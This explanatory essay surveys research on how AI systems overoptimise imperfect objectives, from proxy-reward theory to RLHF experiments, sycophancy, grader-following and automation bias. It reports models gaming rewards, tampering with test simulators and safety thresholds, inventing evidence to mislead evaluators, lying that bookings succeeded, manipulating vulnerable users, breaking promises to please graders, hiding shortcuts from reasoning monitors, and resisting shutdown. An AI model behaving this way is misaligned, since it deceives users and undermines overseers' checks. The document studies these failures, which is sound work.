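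In the runs reported in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), true reward levelled off instead of collapsing, although 41 to 66 per cent of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists further possibilities from earlier theoretical work, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. Optimising an imperfect proxy therefore often, but not always, makes true reward rise and then fall.

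### What happens to attributes that the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions the fall is inevitable and can be arbitrarily large. Neth's argument builds on this proof and shares its main assumptions. Attributes compete for limited resources, each attribute has a minimum level, and the robot's score omits some attributes. More of any attribute is better, and the score rises with each attribute it includes.

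Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), so the true utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so in the model the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy.

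Suppose that the feed starts with little revenue and engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, at (1, 1, 7, 7), and that all floors are zero. If the optimiser raises A and B equally and lowers C and D equally, it passes through these states:

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 6 | 18.81 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
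| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.48 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first trades benefit users, because an extra unit of revenue reduces diversity by only about a seventh of a unit. That reduction grows to one unit at (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is highest, and to seven units at (7, 7, 1, 1). The optimiser makes all these trades because diversity has no weight in the score. In the last step, the score rises by 0.14 and users' utility falls by 1.86. The score rises throughout, so it doesn't show where to stop.

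Neth starts from the result (Theorem 1) that if optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from the score is then at its floor. This is because, if an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could raise the score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the score, so it could not have finished. As Neth's example showed, this alone need not be a loss.

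Theorem 2 gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this holds, then for any score that leaves something out, and any utility however low, some floor is low enough that full optimisation ends at or below that utility. If the requirement fails, so does the guarantee. For instance, if resources capped the plain sum A + B + C + D, moving a unit from diversity to revenue would leave total utility unchanged, however often the robot repeated the trade.

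The recommendation example cannot produce an unlimited loss, because the limit on squares keeps every attribute above −10 even without floors, but a different constraint can. Suppose exp(A) + exp(B) + exp(C) + exp(D) can be at most 4, and every attribute starts at zero, which is the best attainable state. As C and D fall, their exponentials shrink towards zero, so each further cut frees fewer resources than the last. With a floor of −5 under C and D, full optimisation raises the proxy by 1.38 and lowers utility from 0 to −8.6. With a floor of −10, the proxy rises by 1.39 and utility falls to about −18.6. With a floor of −100, the proxy still rises by 1.39, but utility falls to −198.6. An optimiser that maximises only the proxy will keep lowering C and D as far as it can, losing a lot of utility for almost no further gain in the proxy.

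One remedy within the model is a robot that leaves the omitted attributes as they are, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. But a robot that starts from (1, 1, 7, 7) can then do nothing useful, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. They prove that regular correction by a human can also work, under further conditions.

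The model's most doubtful assumption is that the robot can vary each attribute freely, within the limit on resources. Real systems choose actions, and one action usually affects many of the things people care about. For example, it may be hard to fill a feed with meaningful conversation while making its community miserable. Suppose the recommender's controls force well-being to equal engagement quality. Maximising A + B under the same limit on squares then gives a utility of 16.33, compared with 14.14 when the attributes vary freely. If the controls also tie diversity to revenue, utility reaches 20, the highest possible, even though the score still omits half of what matters. On this view, a proxy can be somewhat wrong and still be safe, and the more of what matters it covers, the harder it is to raise the score while ruining what it omits.

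Defenders of the model can reply that these links hold only until a system finds a way around them, and that a more capable system will find more ways. Pan and colleagues' larger networks, for example, learned to hold cars on the ramp, which raised average speed without shortening commutes. The smaller networks had not discovered this. The margin for error then shrinks as systems become more capable, unless proxies improve fast enough to compensate. Proxies might do so, because better AI may also be better at learning what people want. But a proxy's good record with today's system is still weak evidence about how it will work with a stronger one.

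### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that people can usually patch a particular failure once they have identified it, but they worry about the number of possible failures. They imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Somebody could forbid both tricks, but the agent might have countless others.

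Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between two outcomes. In the first, an untrained robot acts at random, falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises a randomly chosen reward function and may leave nothing of the world that people value. The danger in this model comes from a capable agent with too little information about what people want.

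Their main theorem sets a minimum for the information about the true objective that the proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × D(threshold, baseline)

Attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried. The baseline is roughly what the agent achieves by optimising an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins, one whose probability of landing heads equals the threshold and one whose probability equals the baseline. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is about 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits.

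Dividing by attainability makes intuitive sense because an objective that identifies only one safe outcome is of little use if the agent probably can't reach it. To make it likely that the agent can reach at least one safe outcome, the objective has to rank enough of them above the dangerous ones. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective has to rank about a million of them this way.

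Whether 2.3 million bits is a lot depends on the source. The 300,000 comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset contain at most 300,000 bits, because each records only which of two answers was better. But 2.3 million bits is only 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs, and the text that language models learn from contains vastly more information about human preferences. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent, with terabytes to specify one outcome and a list of millions or billions of outcomes. Such totals require safe outcomes to be almost unimaginably rare, because the formula uses the logarithm of the baseline. Reducing the baseline from 0.01 to one in a trillion raises the minimum only from 2.3 million to about 19 million bits. Attainability matters far more, and nobody has measured it for a real system.

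The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. This is clearly false of human preferences, since someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will object to one on Tuesday. In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues group outcomes into categories that are uniformly good or bad, and redefine attainability as the chance of reaching any outcome in a category. They argue that this grouping hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

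The result depends mostly on that argument. Suppose instead that a category contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time, and the minimum information required falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. Real outcomes probably lie between these extremes. The theorem gives good reason to think that a capable agent needs a well-informed objective, but it does not show that the required information cannot be obtained.

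A third assumption is unlimited search, meaning that the agent knows its environment and always finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, which no existing system does. Marklund and colleagues prove that a weaker search can be better, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They model limited capability with a penalty for moving away from harmless, uninformed behaviour, much like the penalty in RLHF. Under a mild condition, for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a level of optimisation pressure that together give a better result than the harmless baseline. The theorem proves only that such a combination exists. It does not identify the right amount of pressure, and the gain might be tiny.

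The analysis applies only to objectives that score outcomes, so it does not cover training a system to imitate human actions, which scores the actions themselves. Developers still have a strong reason to reward outcomes, because they can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Developers also usually stop training early and then keep the model's parameters fixed, so a deployed model may not be optimising its training objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such models are safe.

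Both models assume that the objective stays fixed, but in practice developers collect new ratings and revise the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, should add a gain proportional to the logarithm of k. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. They extrapolated this from their formula and did not test it.

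*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested repeated updates, with a stronger model acting as the expert. Each update realigned the proxy with the expert, but when the proxy had learned only from numerical scores, the language model overoptimised it again within 200 training steps of each update. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was much harder to overoptimise. Revising an objective helps, but an optimiser can overoptimise the revised version before the next revision. How much the proxy learns from each revision seems to matter, as well as how often revisions happen.

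### The case for limiting optimisation

One response to the loss from too much optimisation is to optimise less. Developers already do this when they penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty worked no better than ending training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

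*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a principled limit on how far general-purpose AI is optimised. Nobody can write down exactly what people want, so the objective will always be somewhat wrong. Training does not fully achieve even the written objective, because data, computing power and model capacity are finite. Both errors create a gap, and whether strong optimisation makes that gap harmful depends on how common very large errors are. Developers cannot find this out without a mathematical description of the true objective, which they lack, so they cannot tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. The paper recommends stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting a model's capacity so that it cannot be optimised beyond a certain point.

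They add that the harm may be irreversible. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off or modified, since either would prevent it from achieving that goal. If a strongly optimised agent acts on that reason, people may be unable to correct a mistake after they discover it. The claim that harm may be irreversible depends on how agents behave, which mathematics about proxies cannot settle. Without that claim, the argument supports watching closely for a decline at least as much as it supports a fixed limit.

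The argument is also hard to act on, because developers who cannot locate the point where harm begins cannot tell whether a given limit lies before or after it, or how large a safety margin to leave. A very strict limit would be safe but would give up much of what makes AI useful, including some of the early gains in Gao and colleagues' curves. Maier and colleagues may also be too pessimistic about prediction. Gao and colleagues forecast the gold score well beyond the range they had studied, and Aouad and colleagues' rule ties the limit to the amount of data. Both results come from narrow experiments in which a gold model could score every answer, so they offer a starting point for setting limits on chatbots but little guidance for agents that act in the world.

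Arbital discusses two less drastic forms of restraint. Under mild optimisation, a system looks for a good enough result rather than the best one. Under a conservative strategy, it stays close to plans that people have already approved, which keeps it away from the untested outputs where large errors are most likely. Either could prevent much of the damage even if it worked only most of the time. But somebody has to define "mild" or "close" precisely enough for a machine to follow, and a strong optimiser may find loopholes in that definition, as it does in the original score.

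Each of these limits works better if developers can tell when performance on the true objective has begun to fall. Gao and colleagues could measure this with their gold model, and the teams behind the legal model and the search agent could compare answers with known solutions. Most tasks people give AI systems have neither a gold model nor known solutions, and the nearest substitute is a person's opinion of the output.

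## What happens when the objective is human approval

When a task has no answer key, developers usually train a model on what people think of its outputs. This works well as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they can't, a model can raise its score either by doing the task better or by making its mistakes harder to notice, and developers can't tell from the score which one happened.

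### Correctness, ratings and imitated ratings

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards that the same answer can earn. The *oracle reward* is correctness, as judged by experts with unlimited time or by a complete set of tests. The *human reward* is the rating one person gives the answer, typically within a few minutes. The *training reward*, which developers optimise, is an automatic imitation of that rating, such as the reward model's score in RLHF.

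A model can score well on an automated imitation of human judgement while producing output that people would reject. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that had high word overlap with reference summaries but wrote barely readable text. Readers will reject such a summary, so the damage is limited. The damage is worse if the output also fools people, because then nobody rejects it. This could happen because a reward model, which is trained to imitate human raters, learns their mistakes along with their sound judgements, and earlier studies found that people tend to approve of answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

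Some arithmetic shows how approval can rise without correctness. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, c the share of correct answers that raters approve, and w the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then:

approval = a × c + (1 − a) × w

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80 per cent of its correct answers and 45 per cent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 62.5 per cent. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 70 per cent of them, the approval rate rises to 75 per cent, but the model is still right only half the time. To reach 75 per cent through accuracy alone, it would have to be right about 86 per cent of the time. On a hard task, the model may be unable to improve that much, but it can easily learn a more confident tone.

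The incentive to be correct also weakens as raters approve more wrong answers. In this formula, each extra point of accuracy adds c − w points of approval. This gain falls from 0.35 of a point at the start of the example to 0.1 once raters approve 70 per cent of wrong answers. If raters cannot tell right from wrong at all, c equals w and extra accuracy adds no approval.

### An experiment with hurried evaluators

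Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare what evaluators approved with what was correct. In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average), chose between one right and one wrong answer, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

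The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, the team trained one version against a task-specific reward model, itself trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments. They trained another against a general reward model based on users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they based the reward on how evaluators checked programs. In a pilot, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise. This crude rule correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

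The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the team had dropped people who did badly or carelessly in a training round. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, which took about 150 hours in all.

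| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

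Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. Their errors rose much more than approval did, which implies that they also rejected more of the correct answers than before.

Carelessness does not explain the errors. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The errors were also widespread, as between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the case, did worse after the model was trained.

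The evaluators' written comments show that the reading model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsense. After training, it invented quotations and statistics that fitted its answer. In response to a question about open-access publishing, it made up figures for an economic benefit to Australia, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. It also stopped giving the self-contradictory arguments that had made the earlier model easy to catch.

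The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators could no longer follow the logic and had to rely on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the tests in the dataset. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the dataset's tests and was laid out clearly enough for the evaluator to find the mistake.

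As a check, the team also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Accuracy went up, and evaluators approved far fewer wrong outputs than they did after training on imitated ratings. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. In the reading task, however, the model's explanations were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, because training did not reward good explanations.

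### The missing story

Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the experiment. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, appeared on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. They had meant to build on the experiment and began by rerunning its code. Their results largely matched the published ones, except that the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98 per cent of the questions. Even before RLHF, the model answered B 88.5 per cent of the time.

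The cause was in the training data, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the passage. The original paper lists these inputs in an appendix but does not discuss what they leave out.

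This is the case where c equals w in the arithmetic above. A reward model without access to the story has no basis for scoring a true claim about it above a false one, so it can reward only how an argument sounds. Because correctness went unrewarded and the language model mostly could not have found the right answer anyway, training could improve little except persuasion.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed one of the three cases, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in far longer texts, and had the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to about 50.

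They conclude that the missing text fully accounts for the reward hacking in the original training runs, but their own follow-up test doesn't quite support this. When they kept the new model and the step-by-step reasoning but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. Their definition of reward hacking requires a fall, so this run didn't show it even though the text was missing, and something else must have contributed to it in the original runs. Wen and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't require a fall, though, because a model that gains reward while its accuracy stays at chance has still learned something other than the task. The repair does establish that the same kind of training makes a model much more accurate when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can check it.

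The programming result is harder to assess. The experiment's code also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task. They did not repeat the human study either, so nobody knows whether a model trained with the full story would also mislead evaluators.

The original paper's first author defended the setup by arguing that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids. Both sides agree that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but they disagree about how much that incentive affects models in ordinary training. The original figures are poor evidence on that question. They are better evidence about the narrower case in which nobody who supplies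 the reward can check the answer. In that case, models learned to persuade an automatic judge, and their arguments also persuaded people who had the passage in front of them. How often this happens in practice depends on how often raters judge things they cannot check, which presumably becomes more common as models take on harder work.

### Users' approval and sycophancy

Chandna and colleagues are less sceptical about feedback from users than about feedback from paid raters, because the incentive to please users has already had visible effects in products. Companies have good reasons to want user feedback, since it is free, arrives continuously, and measures the satisfaction that keeps customers. But a thumbs-up from a tired or hurried user counts as much as one from a careful user, and people like to be agreed with. The usual result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter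 users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company began to withdraw the update three days after its release. In an account published in May, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automatic evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. Because the update combined several changes, it is unclear how much of the flattery the new reward caused. But the case does show that a company can't rely on a trial that measures approval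 to reveal that its model has become too eager to please.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, in one of which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who spoke to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

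People rated the sycophantic version more highly even though a single conversation with it left them less willing to make peace, so a company that trained a model to maximise these ratings would get more flattery. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not what they did afterwards. Some participants may also have been in the right, which would make the advice less harmful to them. But that would not explain why the sycophantic version earned more trust, since it agreed with people whether or not they were right.

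It is less clear how much sycophancy comes from optimising for approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work that found sycophancy in language models and some evidence that RLHF contributes to it. But models also learn from text in which people flatter each other, so some sycophancy may be present before they are trained on human ratings.

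### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by starting with a model that mostly behaved well and observing how feedback changed it. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave thumbs up or down. They trained it on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

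Within a few rounds, the model learned a different behavior in each of four kinds of conversation. In *therapy-talk*, the user wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged, and the model learned to encourage drug use. In *booking-assistance*, the user asked for a ticket but could not see that the booking tool always failed, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In *action-advice*, the user was undecided about a harmful act that they would enjoy in the short term, and the model learned to leave out the act's drawbacks. In *political-questions*, the user had strong opinions, and the model learned to agree with extreme political views.

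These simulated users all rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. So Williams and colleagues made most therapy users sensible and only a few "gameable", meaning the model could win their approval by harmful means. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

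The model had a description of each user, so it could encourage drug use with the gameable 2 per cent and still be careful with the other 98 per cent. If it had had to treat everybody alike, encouraging drug use would have lost far more approval than it won. In most of these experiments, the descriptions of gameable users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, which made the task easier, but the result held without such hints. Feedback from users is riskier than feedback from paid raters for the same reason. A model usually knows nothing about paid raters, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but not ones that fit a particular person.

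The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the scores did not differ at all, because the benchmarks contained nothing that resembled those users.

The team's remedies had mixed results. Adding safety-training data, up to three quarters of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk but improved benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having a second model veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, it led the model to stop lying about bookings and use a subtler form of deception, talking users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

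The users were all simulated, since deploying such a model on real people would be unethical, and their ratings are guesses about how people behave. Williams and colleagues argue that it is enough if a small minority of users rate in these ways, and the GPT-4o episode makes that easy to believe. Their result is best read as showing that the method can find and exploit such a minority, not as an estimate of how often deployed chatbots do so. It also depends on training with little to counterbalance users' ratings. OpenAI's main reward seems to have counterbalanced them until the update weakened it.

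### Models that follow the grader

As developers replace human raters with automatic graders, a model can also learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and define it by how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to help the user, as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

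The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They wrote thousands of documents, such as fake news articles and company memos, from an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the user. They used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test.

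The documents had to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The team tested the improved method on three models it had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

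They then applied it to checkpoints, copies saved partway through training, of OpenAI's o3 model. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or the company's leadership, although the strength of the trend varied. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, such as between users and the leadership. The training had apparently made the model more sensitive to graders, not just more responsive to instructions in general.

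In another test, which measured honesty, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time and an early checkpoint 40 per cent. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty, the figures were 9 and 24 per cent. A developer who tested the model only under the second condition would have concluded that training had made it more honest.

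The checkpoints came from a run aimed at capabilities and had received no safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tests covered only coding tasks, and the documents may have favoured one party in ways the team did not notice. But safety training may not remove the tendency. If a model misbehaves because it believes the grader will reward it, training against the misbehaviour may teach it only that this grader disapproves. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) predicts that more varied training with the same computing power will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as pleasing the grader.

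Explicitly training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in reward hacking raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. This suggests that a model that has learned to cheat on tests also becomes more responsive to graders in general.

The trend in released models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested in the same way. By December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating benefits users whatever the reason for it, but it is limited evidence about what the models are aiming at, because a model that aims to satisfy graders will also stop cheating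 once it expects them to penalise cheating.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating. This works only if the reasoning stays honest, which is less likely if the reasoning also affects the reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

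Over the course of training, features of the model's solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, but the model used terms related to reward hacking 61 per cent less often, so anyone reading its reasoning might have thought that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that it never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, the number it never mentioned roughly quadrupled.

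This was a small run that did not produce a released model, and Google had to infer the hacks from features of the solutions, which is another imperfect measure. But in a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The silence therefore seems to have come from the penalty rather than from longer training.

Answers lost reward if they mentioned taking a shortcut but not if they took the same shortcut silently, so training made silent shortcuts more common. The model did not need to plan any concealment for this to happen. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The policy leaves some bad reasoning uncorrected, but it keeps the reasoning useful to the people who check it.

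## Why people who rely on a system do not notice the gap

Most users decide whether to act on a system's output without ever seeing its objective or reading its reasoning. Even a careful person can therefore miss the gap, and people tend to become less careful as a system continues to perform well.

### What the user does not see

A system's output is usually good in the respect that the system optimised, which is often the one the user can check. A driver can confirm that the route took 23 minutes as promised, but the screen shows nothing about the school. Chatbots also write false statements in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) warns that users mistake this polish for reliability. It mentions lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented.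 The citations presumably looked like any others, so the lawyers would have had to look them up to discover that the cases did not exist.

Users also rarely see what the system could have produced instead. A company that uses software to shortlist ten job applicants never meets the better candidate whom the software ranked eleventh. Its managers may be happy with the people they hire even if the software rejected someone excellent. The audit of Twitter's feed could measure this kind of loss because the researchers also collected a chronological feed for comparison, whereas an ordinary user has only one feed.

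The harm may fall on someone else, such as the families on the narrow street, who have no way of reporting it to the app. It may also come too late for the user to connect it with its cause. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that financial, dietary and career advice can take a long time to prove right or wrong. Even then the result is hard to interpret. A job application, for example, can fail for many reasons besides a badly written letter. Some questions about history, politics or a quarrel between friends never get a decisive answer.

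Some faults show only across many cases, as with the health-care algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. A chatbot might advise women to ask for salaries 3 per cent lower than it suggests to equally experienced men. Each woman would receive a plausible figure, and somebody would have to compare hundreds of conversations to find the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues add that several organisations may buy the same system, and then all of them have its faults. That also leaves fewer places with different results to compare.

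Finally, when a system has a good record, most checks find nothing, so checking feels like a waste of time. If checking an output takes five minutes and one output in 50 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer works for more than four hours, on average, to find an error. If the system improves until one in 500 is wrong, the same reviewer needs more than 40 hours. A busy person will reasonably check less, and the remaining errors are then more likely to get through. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. The review found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have many other things to attend to.

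### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose that a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer opens a tenth of them at random, which on average includes two of the wrong ones, and recognises half of the errors in the outputs they open. The number of errors found is then, on average:

20 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1

If a system's true error rate is 2 per cent, a reviewer who recognises half of the errors will record an average of one in 100 checked outputs. If the reviewer's skill then declines, perhaps through lack of practice, and they recognise only a fifth of the errors, they will record an average of 0.4. The recorded error rate will have fallen by 60 per cent, although the true rate has not changed.

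A manager who sees only the record cannot tell this from real progress. If the system had improved from 20 errors to 8 and the reviewer had stayed just as good, the reviewer would also find 0.4 errors on average. The manager may even respond by cutting the checks to a twentieth of the outputs. The reviewer would then find only 0.2 errors on average, while the recorded error rate would stay at 0.4 per cent.

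Chance makes the record even less informative. The reviewer finds no errors in about 36 per cent of such batches with the original skill, and in about 67 per cent with the reduced skill. With the reduced skill, the reviewer would find no errors in three batches in a row about 30 per cent of the time, even though those batches would contain 60 wrong outputs.

All this assumes the favourable case, in which errors are unrelated to one another and more checking finds more of them. At the original skill level, a reviewer who opened all 1,000 outputs would find 10 of the 20 errors, and a second, equally skilled reviewer working independently would find half of the remaining 10.

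Systematic errors have a common cause, so a reviewer tends to recognise all of them or none. Suppose the 20 wrong outputs all rest on the same outdated medical guideline, and half of all reviewers know that it has changed. The average number found is still one. But a reviewer who doesn't know finds none of the errors, however many outputs they open, and a colleague with the same training will probably miss them too. The harm is also concentrated on one kind of patient. The one advantage is that a reviewer who recognises the error can look for other cases and correct the cause.

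A flawed objective tends to produce systematic errors, because a system that has found a way to raise its score will use it wherever it works. If the score depends on human approval, training also favours errors that people fail to recognise. A reviewer who catches half of all ordinary mistakes may therefore catch a much smaller share of these.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The system's answer can affect how well the reviewer judges, which the arithmetic does not account for. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, older automated systems led users in aviation and monitoring tasks to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that the systems had not flagged. The report finds evidence of the same bias with AI, though the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the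 interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe a broader dependence on AI that they call "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They tested this by giving participants seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation, to others.

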